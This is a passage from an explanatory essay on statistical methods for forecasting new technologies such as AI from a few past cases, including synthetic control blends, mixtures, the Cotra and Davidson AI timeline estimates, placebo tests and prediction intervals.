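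Curth, Poon and colleagues (2023), in *Cautionary Tales on Synthetic Controls in Survival Analyses*, illustrate the split between extrapolation bias and the remaining error with an outcome of exp(x), which multiplies by about 2.72 for each extra unit of x. If the target is at x = 1 and the donors are at 0 and 2, the donors' outcomes are 1 and 7.39. Weighting them equally matches the target's attribute exactly, so there is no extrapolation bias, but the blend's outcome is 4.19, about 1.5 above the true value of 2.72. Either donor alone would give a worse forecast, because the first is 1.7 too low and the second is 4.7 too high.

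Where a curve flattens out, as adoption does near saturation, the blend is too low. Tian (2023), in *The Synthetic Control Method with Nonlinear Outcomes*, gives an example with an S-shaped curve that levels off at 5. The target, at x = 5, has a true outcome of 4.4. Blending a close donor at 6 with a distant one at 1 gives an outcome about 0.5 too low. Using the donors at 6 and 7 requires a negative weight (twice the first minus the second), but the error is only about 0.2. Tian finds that spreading the weight over more donors generally works better when the outcome is nearly linear, and using only the nearest ones works better when it is highly nonlinear.

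### Changing the scale

In the exponential example, taking logarithms solves the problem. The logarithms of the donors' outcomes are 0 and 2, their average is 1, and converting back gives the correct value, about 2.72. Taking the logarithm of the odds turns Tian's S-curve into a straight line, provided the forecaster knows where the curve levels off.

This works perfectly only if nothing else affects the outcome. Suppose that luck doubles each case's outcome half the time and halves it the other half. These shocks average to zero on a logarithmic scale, but on the original scale they multiply the outcome by 1.25 on average (the mean of 2 and 0.5), which raises the target's expected outcome from 2.72 to 3.40. The blend of logarithms rises by less, because half the time one donor's good luck cancels the other's bad luck.

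| | No luck involved | Average with luck |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Ordinary blend | 4.19 | 5.24 |
| Blend of logarithms | 2.72 | 3.06 |

Curth and colleagues derive the general result for noise that is normally distributed on the logarithmic scale with variance σ². If m is the target's expected logarithm, the target's average outcome is exp(m + σ²/2), whereas the average for a perfectly matched blend of logarithms is

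exp(m + (σ²/2) Σ wⱼ²)

The sum of squared weights is below 1 whenever more than one donor contributes, so this blend is too low on average. The shortfall grows with the noise and with the number of donors that share the weight. But the blend has the right median, so forecasters who want the median don't need to correct it.

To forecast an average, analysts usually multiply a regression forecast that has been converted back from logs by exp(σ²/2), a factor that *Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models* (2022) derives. This factor is too large for a blend, because the donors' outcomes already contain some of the noise. The correct factor is exp((σ²/2)(1 − Σ wⱼ²)).

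Both factors depend on the noise being normal. If it isn't, a few outliers can inflate σ² and every forecast with it, as *Bayesian Causal Forests for Zero-Inflated Continuous Outcomes* (2026) warns. The paper describes an alternative for regression, Duan's smearing estimator, which doesn't assume any particular distribution. It converts each past error back from logarithms and averages the results. In the example, the errors are doublings and halvings, so the estimator gives a factor of 1.25, the average of 2 and 0.5. But with only a dozen technologies, one or two large errors could dominate the average.

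### Forecasting when something will happen

Many technology forecasts estimate a length of time, such as the number of years until half of all homes have a product. Medical researchers also estimate a length of time when they study how long patients survive. They often assume that each characteristic multiplies the time by some factor, which makes the logarithm of time linear in the characteristics.

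Suppose two old technologies took 5 and 45 years to reach half of all homes, and a new one matches an equal blend of them.

| What the forecaster averages | Forecast | Correct if attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 25 years | add or subtract years |
| Logarithms of years | 15 years | multiply the time |
| Speeds (1/5 and 1/45 per year) | 9 years | add to the speed |

Every row uses the same donors, weights and attributes, so a good match on the attributes cannot show which forecast to believe. If the middle row is correct and there is noise, the median wait is 15 years and the mean is longer.

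Curth and colleagues tested the first two options on records of breast cancer patients. From 2,091 women who had received neither hormone therapy nor chemotherapy, they selected a group with better prospects than average and tried to reproduce its survival times from those of the remaining women. After they removed the closest matches from the donor pool, ordinary blends tended to overestimate survival and blends of logarithms tended to underestimate it, as the theory predicts. The ordinary blend could predict individual survival times better than the nearest match, but the blend of logarithms did substantially worse than the ordinary one. Curth and colleagues suggest that the noise may have been too large, or that survival times may not follow the multiplicative model. A forecaster should therefore test a logarithmic scale on past cases before relying on it.

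Incomplete records can bias a blend. In the same data, only 50 to 70 percent of the women had died within ten years, and blends made only from women with a recorded date of death underestimated survival time. Similarly, a product that never reached half of all homes has no date to average, and leaving it out would make the forecast for a new product too early. Curth and colleagues kept the incomplete records and treated a blend as having experienced the event only if donors with at least half of the weight had. A technology forecaster using this rule would sometimes have to answer "not within 30 years" instead of giving a date.

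### Destructive and easy to copy

Attributes interact when the effect of one depends on the level of another. Suppose a forecaster scores technologies from 1 to 10 on how destructive they are and how easy they are to copy, and the risk of catastrophe is the product of the two scores.

| | Destructiveness | Ease of copying | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Ordinary software | 1 | 10 | 10 |
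| Equal blend of the two | 5.5 | 5.5 | 10 |
| A real technology with the blend's scores | 5.5 | 5.5 | 30 |
| A technology as destructive as nuclear weapons and as easy to copy as software | 10 | 10 | 100 |

For the technology in the last row, the blend's forecast is 90 points too low. About 70 of those points are extrapolation bias, because the blend has only about half the technology's score on each attribute. The other 20 are interpolation bias, which would remain even for a technology that the blend matched exactly. Any weighting of these two donors gives a forecast of 10.

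Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the attributes become additive again, but the target is still outside the convex hull. A forecaster could reach the target with a third donor that scores 1 on both attributes and has a risk of 1. Weights of 1, 1 and −1 on the three logarithms then give a risk of 10 × 10 ÷ 1 = 100, which is correct.

This works only if the forecaster knows that the scores multiply. If they added instead, the three donors would have risks of 11, 11 and 2, almost the same as before, but the new technology's risk would be 20. The forecaster could hardly tell the two rules apart from the donors' records, yet the two forecasts differ by a factor of five. To find out which rule is right, the forecaster would need a past technology that was both destructive and easy to copy, and a precedent that close would leave little need for a blend.

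Che, Meng and Miratrix (2024) simulated a similar arrangement in *Caliper Synthetic Matching*. The target cases were either low on both of two attributes or high on both, while most of the donors were high on one and low on the other. An equal mix of the two types of donor matches the targets' average on each attribute, so a routine check would not reveal a problem. But the outcome depended on the combination of attributes, and methods that ignored this interaction were badly biased. Matching the distribution of each attribute separately would have been enough if the outcome had been additive.

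### Reasons to expect rough additivity

The best theoretical argument for linearity is that many outcomes are averages. Shi, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *On the Assumptions of Synthetic Control Methods*, point out that a state's smoking rate is an average over its residents. Suppose one kind of person smokes 200 packs a year and another smokes 50. A state with 30 percent of the first kind and 70 percent of the second averages 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 50 = 95 packs. The average is linear in the mix of people, however complicated each person's reasons for smoking are, so a blend of states that matches another state's mix also matches its average.

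For synthetic control to work on states, people of the same kind must behave alike in every state, and each state's mix of people must stay stable over time. There must also be at least as many donors as there are kinds of people that distinguish the states. The donors don't all have to be the same sort of unit, so Chicago could be a donor for California.

A technology's total use is also a sum over many separate uses. If 60 percent of AI's potential uses are like those of the internet and 40 percent are like those of electricity, and each kind spreads as it did before, a 60–40 blend is exactly right. This assumes that an office in 2026 would take up the electricity-like uses at the same pace as an office in 1900. It also assumes that the uses spread independently, so that adopting AI for one task doesn't make an office quicker to adopt it for another.

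The argument supports matching on the mix of uses, or on early outcomes that reflect it, but not on averages of other attributes. If everyone in one state is 40 and another state is split evenly between people aged 20 and 60, both have an average age of 40, but their smoking rates could be very different. Shi and colleagues warn against matching on such summaries for this reason. Matching on a technology's average fall in price has the same problem. The argument also doesn't cover outcomes such as a nuclear war, which is a single event rather than an average over many users.

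If the mix is only roughly right, the error may still be small. *On the Misspecification of Linear Assumptions in Synthetic Control* (Nazaret, Shi and Blei, 2023) proves that the error is at most ℓ × W, where W measures how far the blend's mix of people is from the target's, and ℓ is the most the expected outcome can change per unit of difference between people. The paper uses census data to calculate such limits for California's cigarette sales. Actual sales stayed within the limits before the state's tobacco program and fell outside them afterward, so imperfect matching is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

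Using only nearby donors also helps, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. In the exponential example, moving the donors from 0 and 2 to 0.9 and 1.1 reduces the blend's error from about 1.5 to 0.014, while either of the closer donors alone is off by more than 0.25. Che and colleagues prove more generally that if every donor is within a distance c of the target, the bias is at most proportional to c, and that if the blend also matches the target exactly, the bias shrinks faster than c does. Penalized synthetic control relies on the same fact. With only 20 or so past technologies, however, there may be no donors that close.

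### Thresholds, complements and feedback

Some outcomes change abruptly at a threshold. Uranium below the critical mass does not produce a partial explosion, so averaging a case below the threshold with one above it predicts a result that never happens. The limit from Nazaret and colleagues doesn't help here, because a tiny difference near the threshold can change the outcome enormously, which makes ℓ huge.

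When inventions depend on each other, their effects don't simply add. An electric motor is of little use to a factory without a power supply, and the supply is worth much less without motors. If one donor had the supply and another had the motors, a forecaster who averaged them would miss most of the gain from having both.

Feedback makes the error grow over time. If wider use of a technology lowers its cost, or the technology speeds up its own improvement, growth can compound. Suppose two donors and the target all start at 1. One donor grows by 10 percent a year, the other by 50 percent, and the target by 30 percent, halfway between them.

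| After | Target | Equal blend | Blend is too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0% |
| 2 years | 1.69 | 1.73 | 2% |
| 4 years | 2.86 | 3.26 | 14% |
| 10 years | 13.8 | 30.1 | 119% |

In the first two years, ordinary noise would hide the difference. By the tenth year, the forecast is more than twice the true figure, even though the attribute matched perfectly throughout. Blending the logarithms instead gives 12.2 after ten years, which is much closer to the true figure. A forecaster with four years of data on AI might see a small gap opening, but could not easily tell whether it came from nonlinearity, the wrong donors or chance.

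### Testing for additivity

If a blend can match the attributes or the early outcomes but not both, the attributes may not combine additively. In Engelbrektson's example, where the outcome is the square of the attribute, equal weights match the attribute but not the outcome, while weights of 0.625 and 0.375 match the outcome but give an attribute of 1.75 instead of 2. A missing attribute could cause the same conflict, though, and noise can hide it.

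The theory of conjoint measurement, from mathematical psychology, offers a stricter test of whether the attributes would add up on any scale, using only the ranking of the outcomes. The simplest condition is that if easier copying raises the risk from harmless technologies, it must also raise the risk from destructive ones. Checking this takes at least four technologies: a harmless one and a destructive one that are easy to copy, and one of each that are hard to copy.

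A further condition, double cancellation, involves three levels of each attribute. Suppose a product's price fall can be slow, medium or fast, and few, some or most firms can use the product. Suppose also that adoption is higher with a medium fall and few firms than with a slow fall and some firms, and higher with a fast fall and some firms than with a medium fall and most firms. If the attributes are additive on any scale, adoption must then be higher with a fast fall and few firms than with a slow fall and most firms, because adding the first two inequalities and cancelling the terms they share gives the third.

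A single check of this kind requires six technologies that are alike in every other respect, and the full grid requires nine. With three attributes the grid has 27 combinations, and with five, 243. Even if every check succeeds, this shows only that the data fit some additive scale, not which scale to use. The product rule in the nuclear example would satisfy both conditions, because its logarithm is additive.

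The more familiar approach is to fit a regression across many technologies, with a term for each attribute and each pair of attributes. Three attributes require 7 coefficients, including the constant, and six require 22. Under a common rule of thumb of ten cases per coefficient, these regressions would need 70 and 220 technologies.

Interactions are also harder to detect than the effects of single attributes. Suppose a researcher divides technologies evenly into four groups, high or low on each of two attributes, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the effect of one attribute is as large as the standard deviation of the noise, the researcher needs about 32 technologies. Detecting an interaction of that size requires about 125, because an interaction is a difference between two differences and its estimate has twice the standard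 error. Detecting one half as large requires about 500. With 20 technologies, the researcher would be likely to detect an interaction only if it were at least about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the noise.

Testing whether blending works well enough is more practical. A forecaster can treat each donor in turn as the target, compare the blend's error with that of the nearest match, and repeat the comparison with years, logarithms and speeds. Kellogg and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their Spanish test, without the changes of scale. Across 13 regions, the typical error in output per head was $289 for the standard blend, $496 for matching and $261 for the average of the two methods. Blending distant regions therefore caused less error overall than relying on imperfect matches.

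But a close early match did not guarantee an accurate prediction. The standard blend matched the early years best in Andalusia, where its typical error was $3, but its later error there was $501. In Castile and León, its early error was $28 and its later error only $81. Regions of one country probably have far more in common than electricity, nuclear weapons and the internet do, so forecasters would have to repeat the comparison on technologies before they could rely on blending them.

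## Should past cases be averaged into one path or kept as separate possibilities?

A forecaster who doubts that a new technology will follow a path between those of its donors can keep the donors separate and give each one a probability. The result is a mixture, which is easy to confuse with a blend because both use weights that sum to one. Someone who calls AI "40 percent internet and 60 percent electricity" may mean that AI resembles the two in those proportions, so its path should run between theirs, a little closer to electricity's. Or they may mean that AI will follow one of the two paths, with a 40 percent chance that it follows the internet's.

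CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety organization, recommends combining forecasts with mixtures, but its example is closer to a blend. One method suggests 3 to 4 years between major breakthroughs, another suggests 1.5 to 2, and the combined forecast is 2 to 3 years with extra uncertainty. A mixture would put little probability on 2 to 3 years, because that range lies between the two methods' estimates.

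### Same weights, different forecasts

Suppose two old technologies took 10 and 40 years to reach half of all homes. Luck affected both figures, so each would vary with a standard deviation of 3 years if history were rerun. A forecast for a new technology gives each old one a weight of one-half.

The blend gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 25 years. To find its spread, we need two rules: multiplying a random quantity by w multiplies its variance by w², and the variances of independent quantities add up. Each donor has a variance of 3² = 9, so the blend's variance is

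0.5² × 9 + 0.5² × 9 = 4.5

and its standard deviation is about 2.1 years. More generally, as Curth and colleagues point out, if every donor has the same variance σ² and their luck is independent, the blend's variance is

σ² Σ wⱼ²

The sum of squared weights is 1 when a single donor has all the weight, and 1/n when n donors share it equally. For West Germany's published weights it is 0.27, so if the five donor countries' shocks were independent and equally large, the standard deviation of the blend's shocks would be about half that of a single country's.

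In the mixture, one of the two histories repeats itself, but we don't know which. The mean is again 25 years. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, give the variance as the average variance of the separate forecasts plus the variance of their means:

Σ pⱼσⱼ² + Σ pⱼ(mⱼ − m)²

Here pⱼ is the probability of donor j's path, mⱼ is its mean and m is the overall mean. In the example, the variance is 9 + 0.5 × (10 − 25)² + 0.5 × (40 − 25)² = 234, which gives a standard deviation of 15.3 years. Almost all of the variance, 225 of the 234, comes from not knowing which donor is right.

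| | Mean | Standard deviation | 90 percent range | Chance of 20 to 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 25 years | 2.1 | 21.5 to 28.5 | 98% |
| Mixture | 25 years | 15.3 | 6 to 44 | Under 0.1% |

A forecaster who reports only the mean leaves out this difference. It matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to prepare for the technology to arrive within 15 years, because the chance of that is about one in a million under the blend and 48 percent under the mixture.

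Even if blending is right, the blend's 2.1 years also understates the forecast's uncertainty. It measures how much the donors' luck moves their average, but the new technology will have luck of its own. If that luck also has a variance of 9, the forecast error has a variance of 9 + 4.5 = 13.5, or a standard deviation of 3.7 years. Curth and colleagues warn that blends therefore give wrong answers about how often something takes unusually long. A real technology centered on 25 years, with that variance of 9, would have a 16 percent chance of taking more than 28 years, while the blend's spread implies 8 percent.

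Using the weights from a synthetic control as probabilities would also be a mistake. In the earlier example of an invented technology, Donor B got a weight of 0.3 because adding some of it offset Donor A's slow fall in price. That doesn't imply a 30 percent chance that the new technology will repeat Donor B's history.

### Averaging probabilities or quantiles

People who combine experts' forecasts have a similar choice. They can average the probabilities that the experts give to each outcome, which produces a mixture called a linear opinion pool. Or they can average the quantiles, which are the values that the outcome has a given chance of falling below. In that case they average everyone's 5 percent figure, then everyone's 10 percent figure, and so on.

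In the example, the two donors' 5 percent quantiles are about 5 and 35 years, which average to 20. Their 95 percent quantiles are about 15 and 45, which average to 30. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, explains that averaging the quantiles of bell curves gives another bell curve, whose mean and standard deviation are the averages of the originals. Here, that gives a mean of 25 years and a standard deviation of 3. A blend would have the same spread if the donors' outcomes were perfectly correlated.

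Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proved that averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles always give the same mean, and that averaging quantiles gives the lower variance. Whether lower variance is better depends on whether the forecasters are calibrated, meaning, for example, that outcomes fall inside their 90 percent ranges 90 percent of the time. When calibrated forecasters disagree, averaging their probabilities gives a forecast that is too wide, because each forecaster's range already allows for the chance of being wrong and the averaging adds their disagreement on top. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies this result to forecasts of when something will happen. But experts are often overconfident, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) suggests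 that the extra width helps explain why averaging probabilities has worked well in practice.

The evidence on which method is better is mixed:

- Lichtendahl and colleagues used professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. Averaging quantiles did better, even where averaging probabilities had already given a range that was too narrow.
- Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, used 49 studies of expert judgment. In 28 of them, a standard test at the 5 percent level would reject the averaged quantiles as statistically inaccurate.
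- Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, used weekly forecasts of Covid deaths in the United States. Averaging quantiles was about 5 percent more accurate for the national total, but about 5 percent less accurate on average across the 52 national and state series.

Taylor and Meng propose a compromise between the two methods and use past results to set how close it is to each. The compromise did slightly better overall than averaging probabilities. But Taylor and Meng had 84 weeks of forecasts to learn from, and nobody has a comparable record for forecasts of new technologies.

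For cases without such a record, Howerton and colleagues suggest asking why the forecasts differ. If each one describes a different way the world might be, the differences reflect real uncertainty, and the forecaster should keep them by averaging probabilities. If they are all noisy attempts to describe the same thing, the differences are mostly error, and averaging quantiles removes it.

They tested this with four simulated models of an epidemic among 1,000 people. Two models assumed that immunity wears off and two that it lasts, which made a large difference to the total number of cases in a year. Averaging quantiles gave a distribution that peaked between the two expected results, although neither assumption predicted a peak there. The mixture was more accurate for 84 percent of the simulated outcomes. Fading immunity hardly affected the number of cases in the worst week, for which the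 models differed mainly in how fast they assumed the disease spread. Averaging quantiles was more accurate for 54 percent of those outcomes, and for 71 percent when the true speed was the average of the models' assumed speeds.

### Adoption curves as distributions

Synthetic control has its own version of quantile averaging. *Distributional synthetic controls* (Gunsilius, 2022) estimates a whole distribution, such as all the incomes in a state, instead of only the average. The method picks the weights that minimize the squared gaps between the target's quantiles and a weighted average of the donors' quantiles.

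He uses an example to explain why he does not average probabilities. The target's outcomes form a narrow bell curve around 0, and the four donors' outcomes form curves of the same shape around −4, −2, 2 and 4. Averaging the quantiles with equal weights reproduces the target exactly. Averaging the probabilities gives four separate peaks, none of them at 0.

The advantage reverses when the outcome is a category. *disco* (Gunsilius and Van Dijcke, 2025), a guide to software for the method, gives an example with a target spread evenly over the categories 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each of four donors has 40 percent of its cases in a different category and 20 percent in each of the others. Averaging the shares with equal weights gives exactly 25 percent in every category, while averaging quantiles produces values such as 2.5, which aren't categories. The software therefore offers both methods.

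These distributions describe differences among people or firms within a case, not uncertainty about the future. But they matter for technology forecasts because an adoption curve is a distribution of this kind. Its value at 15 years, for example, is the share of homes that got the product within 15 years.

Suppose homes adopted one old technology around year 10 and another around year 40, and the adoption dates for each had a standard deviation of 3 years. An ordinary synthetic control averages the shares of homes that had adopted each technology by a given year. With equal weights, the blend climbs to 50 percent by about year 17, stays flat until about year 33, and then climbs to 100 percent. Quantile averaging instead averages the dates at which the two technologies reached 10 percent, 20 percent and so on, which gives a single smooth rise centered on year 25.

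The long plateau is the right forecast if half of homes will treat the new product like the first technology and half like the second. This is the earlier case of a technology with a mix of uses, and it gives "40 percent internet" a third meaning. If the typical home will fall somewhere between the two technologies, the smooth curve is right. Blending yearly shares produces the plateau, so a forecaster who does this without considering how homes will behave is assuming the half-and-half split by default.

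Data on individual adopters could help tell the two apart. Kato and Ohda (2023), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Synthetic Control Methods by Density Matching*, assume that the target's distribution is a weighted average of the donors' distributions. The same weights must then reproduce the target's average outcome, its average squared outcome and so on, so Kato and Ohda choose the weights that come closest to doing this. In the example, the average adoption date is year 25 in both versions, but the average squared date is 859 if homes split into two groups and 634 if they all cluster around year 25. For a technology that has just appeared, though, most of the adoption dates needed for this comparison are still in the future.

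### Two mixtures for the arrival of advanced AI

The best-known attempts to forecast advanced AI from several reference cases used mixtures. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when it would become affordable to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. This required an estimate of how much computation the training would take. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists six hypotheses about that amount, each tied to a biological quantity. One sets it equal to all the computation evolution has performed since the first neurons, and another to the computation a person's brain performs while they grow up. Three more combine the brain's processing power with different assumptions about training, and the last uses the size of the human genome.

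Cotra gave the three brain-based hypotheses weights of 15, 30 and 20 percent, according to CeSIA. The other three shared 25 percent, and the remaining 10 percent covered the possibility that all six estimates were much too low. Combining these weights with projections of computing costs and spending gave about a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2055. In 2022 Cotra moved that date to about 2040.

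*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* quotes the economist David Roodman's objection to the averaging, from his review of a 2020 draft. He argued that if all the hypotheses are estimates of the same number, the forecaster should multiply their probability distributions together and rescale the result. For two bell curves, this gives a mean weighted toward the more precise estimate. In the example of 10 and 40 years, the result is 25 years with a standard deviation of 2.1, the same as the blend. Roodman called it weird that the answer can land where neither estimate put much probability. He cared more about pushing forecasters to find out why their frameworks disagreed than about applying the formula mechanically.

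Readers replied that at most one of Cotra's hypotheses could describe the first transformative AI, so multiplying them made no sense. That seems right to me for these hypotheses. Two measurements of the same quantity with errors of about 3 years would almost never come out 30 years apart, so a gap that large is evidence that they measure different things. But Roodman's advice to investigate the disagreement is still good, because a forecaster who uses a mixture can avoid doing so.

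Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what someone should have believed about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person at no greater cost, if they knew only how much effort had gone into it and that it did not exist yet. Davidson treated each unit of effort as a trial that might have succeeded, and used past technologies to help set the chance of success in the first year. After considering reference classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious field was trying to build, Davidson favored a chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

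| Way of counting effort | Initial weight | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 4% |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 8% |
| Computation | 30% | 15% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 0% |

The weighted average of the last column is 8.1 percent. Davidson's central estimate was also about 8 percent, after allowing for the possibility that serious research started later and adjusting the weights for the failure to build AGI so far.

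Davidson multiplied the weight on each hypothesis by the probability of no AGI by 2020 under that hypothesis. This probability was about 82 percent under the calendar-year rule, with a first-year chance of 1 in 300 and a start in 1956, and 100 percent under "impossible". The ratio of the calendar-year weight to the "impossible" weight therefore fell from 3 to about 2.5.

The same step works for a mixture of old technologies. In the example of 10 and 40 years, if the new technology has not reached half of homes after 10 years, the probability of the fast path falls from one-half to one-third. If it still has not done so after 16 years, the probability falls to about 2 percent. The blend's forecast would hardly change, because it predicts a wait of 16 years. Early adoption figures can shift the probabilities sooner, but only if the donors' paths had already diverged at that age.

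Both forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. According to CeSIA, most systematic forecasting projects trends in AI's own record, such as the computation used in training. Current forecasts also give much earlier dates than Cotra's or Davidson's. The use of a mixture is still instructive, particularly because Cotra and Davidson each reserved 10 percent probability for the possibility that none of their main hypotheses held, which a blend cannot represent.

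### Mixing several blends

A blend is appropriate when the new technology's measured attributes lie between the donors' and an in-between technology would have an in-between outcome, so that interpolation bias is small. If adoption is slow mainly because firms must replace equipment, and AI requires about half as much new equipment as electricity did, it is reasonable to forecast an adoption time between electricity's and that of a technology that needed no new equipment. A mixture is appropriate when something unknown will push the outcome toward one donor or another. One such unknown might be whether governments will restrict AI as tightly as nuclear materials.

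Both situations can arise in one forecast. Howerton and colleagues note that forecasts may fall into groups that need one method within each group and another between them. For technologies, a forecaster could build several plausible blends and then mix them:

F(y) = Σ pₖFₖ(y)

Fₖ(y) is the probability under blend k that the outcome is at most y, and pₖ is the probability that blend k is correct. Each Fₖ should include random variation in the new technology's outcome as well as in the donors' outcomes.

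Suppose two consumer products took 10 and 14 years to reach half of homes, and two kinds of infrastructure took 36 and 44 years. The new technology lies halfway between the donors in each pair, but the forecaster doesn't know whether it will spread like a product or like infrastructure. Blending each pair equally gives forecasts of 12 and 40 years, each with an error of about 3.7 years if chance matters as much as before. The forecaster assigns a probability of 60 percent to the product forecast, 30 percent to the infrastructure forecast and 10 percent to neither.

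The product blend implies a 98.5 percent chance of reaching half of homes within 20 years, and the infrastructure blend implies almost none. With a weight of 0.6, the product blend contributes 0.6 × 98.5, or about 59 percentage points, to the combined chance. The 10 percent of the weight given to neither blend could add between 0 and 10 points, so the forecast is 59 to 69 percent.

The same approach works when the blends differ because of a technical choice. For the earlier technology outside the convex hull, the forecast was 57 or 75 percent of homes, depending on the weight given to price. A mixture keeps both forecasts, while averaging them to 66 percent would hide the disagreement.

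Matching attributes gives the weights within each blend but not the probability of each blend. Cotra and Davidson set their probabilities largely by judgment. Hindcasts on older technologies could give a rough estimate of how often each kind of blend comes closest to what happened. If one kind came closest in 12 of 20 independent cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate would be roughly 39 to 78 percent.

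## How uncertain is a forecast made from one new case and a few donors?

Each blend needs a range of error around it, whether a forecaster uses one blend or mixes several. The blend's variance covers only chance variation in the donors, so the range must also account for errors from the weights, the choice of donors, shocks that hit only the target, and changes in how the world works.

### Sources of error

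The earlier simulations showed that weights fitted to a short record can be badly wrong even when the match is perfect. Suppose two old products were both in 10 percent of homes after four years, but after fifteen years one was in 40 percent and the other in 80. Any split of the weight between them matches a new product that is in 10 percent of homes after four years, so the fifteen-year forecast could be anything from 40 to 80 percent. *Graph-Regularized Synthetic Control for Stable Counterfactual Estimation under Donor Redundancy* (2026) points out that when donors have similar early records, a little noise can change the weights a lot.

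The usual calculation also treats the donor pool as fixed, even though an analyst chose it. *Bayesian Donor Set Selection in Synthetic Controls* (2026) estimates the set of donors together with the weights and the outcome. This accounts for uncertainty about which of the listed candidates belong in the pool, but not for the possibility that a good donor was never listed.

Some shocks affect only the target. A court ruling or a shortage of parts might slow a new technology when nothing similar happened to the donors. The target may also drift for reasons unrelated to the donors, and *The Harmonic Synthetic Control Method* (2026) warns that the weights can then go to donors that drifted the same way by chance.

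Finally, a change in the world may affect the target more than it affects any donor. *Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks* (2026) simulates this with oil prices. The average error of synthetic difference-in-differences was close to zero when oil prices kept their old relation to the countries' shared trend, but much larger when prices departed from that relation and the target was more exposed to them than any donor was. Adding two donors that were even more exposed removed roughly half of the error.

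### The placebo test

When researchers study a past event, they usually judge the result with a placebo test. Abadie describes the steps:

1. Calculate the target's blend, and measure its typical error before the event and after it. Divide the later error by the earlier one.
2. Pretend that the event happened to one of the donors. Build a blend for that donor from all the other cases, including the real target, and calculate the same ratio.
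3. Repeat this for every donor.
4. Count the cases, target included, whose ratio is at least as large as the target's. Divide by the total number of cases to get the p-value.

With J donors, and with r₁ as the target's ratio, this is

p = (number of cases with rⱼ ≥ r₁) ÷ (J + 1)

California had the highest ratio among the 39 states in the tobacco study, so its p-value was 1/39, or 0.026. The 2020 draft of Abadie's guide has the inequality in the p-value formula backwards, which would have given California a p-value of 1.

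Dividing by the early error stops a donor that never had a good match from looking as if something had happened to it. The choice greatly affects the result for West Germany. Liu and Xu (2026), in *Unit-Level Conformal Inference for Panel Counterfactuals*, rebuilt the blends from past incomes alone and ranked the cases by their average later error in dollars, without dividing. West Germany came seventh of 17, for a p-value of 0.41. When they tested each year from 1990 to 2003 separately, they could rule out a zero effect in nine of the 14 years if they divided by the early error, and in none if they didn't. West Germany's early error was the second smallest of the 17, so an ordinary gap in dollars was large relative to that error.

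With only four years of data, the ratio would be unreliable, because the early error could be tiny by chance, and dividing by it would make any later error look large.

The p-value has its textbook meaning if chance decided which case experienced the event. That is rarely plausible for whole countries. Abadie illustrates the problem with German reunification, asking, "France would reunify with whom?" Lei and Sudijono (2024), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, calculated that California's result would remain significant at the 5 percent level if every state's chance of adopting the tobacco program was within a factor of about 1.4 of an equal chance. If the chances were more unequal than that, the result might lose significance.

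### The floor set by a small donor pool

The target always counts in its own ranking, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1 divided by the total number of cases, target and donors together. With 16 donors, as in the German study, the lowest possible value is 1/17, or 0.059. With 8 donors it is 1/9, or 0.11. A result at the 5 percent level requires at least 19 donors, however large the effect.

Researchers have tried several ways around this limit. Lei and Sudijono leave out two cases at a time instead of one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of cases. In simulations with 30 states and a test at the 2 percent level, where the ordinary test can never detect an effect, their test detected large effects and kept false positives below 2 percent. But the false positive rate they can guarantee for any particular dataset is higher. With nine cases and a nominal 5 percent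 test, the guarantee allows a rate of up to 1/9, which equals the smallest p-value the ordinary test can give.

*Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan* (2025) combines placebo places with placebo dates, which are earlier than the regulation's actual start. This gives a finer scale of p-values, although tests on overlapping years of one record are not independent. *Exponential Family Synthetic Controls* (2026) fits a model to the real states, uses it to generate panels of 80 artificial states, and draws 5,000 placebo results from them. The paper notes that these are not literal reshufflings of the observed states. More draws allow smaller p-values, but the p-values are only as reliable as the model that generated the artificial states.

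AI has no later error to rank, so a forecaster cannot run the placebo test on it, but the donors' later errors are still useful.

### Learning from the target's own past errors

Another group of methods produces a range of values instead of a p-value. Cattaneo, Feng and Titiunik (2019), in *Prediction Intervals for Synthetic Control Methods*, split the error of a blend in two:

target's outcome − blend = (error from the weights) + (later shock)

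The error from the weights comes from fitting them to limited, noisy data. To estimate it, Cattaneo and colleagues simulate noise like that in the early record, work out how far the weights could have moved while staying positive and summing to one, and record how much the prediction changes. The later shock covers all other error, including any mismatch between the blend and the target that would remain even with the best possible weights.

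Suppose a blend forecasts that 45 percent of homes will have a product. The error from the weights has a 95 percent chance of lying between −4 and +5 points, and the later shock has a 95 percent chance of lying between −6 and +6 points. Adding both sets of limits to the forecast gives a range of 35 to 56 percent. The chance that either error falls outside its limits is at most 10 percent, so the range has at least a 90 percent chance of containing the outcome. The software guide *scpi* (2022) calls this a prediction interval, not a confidence interval, because the outcome is random.

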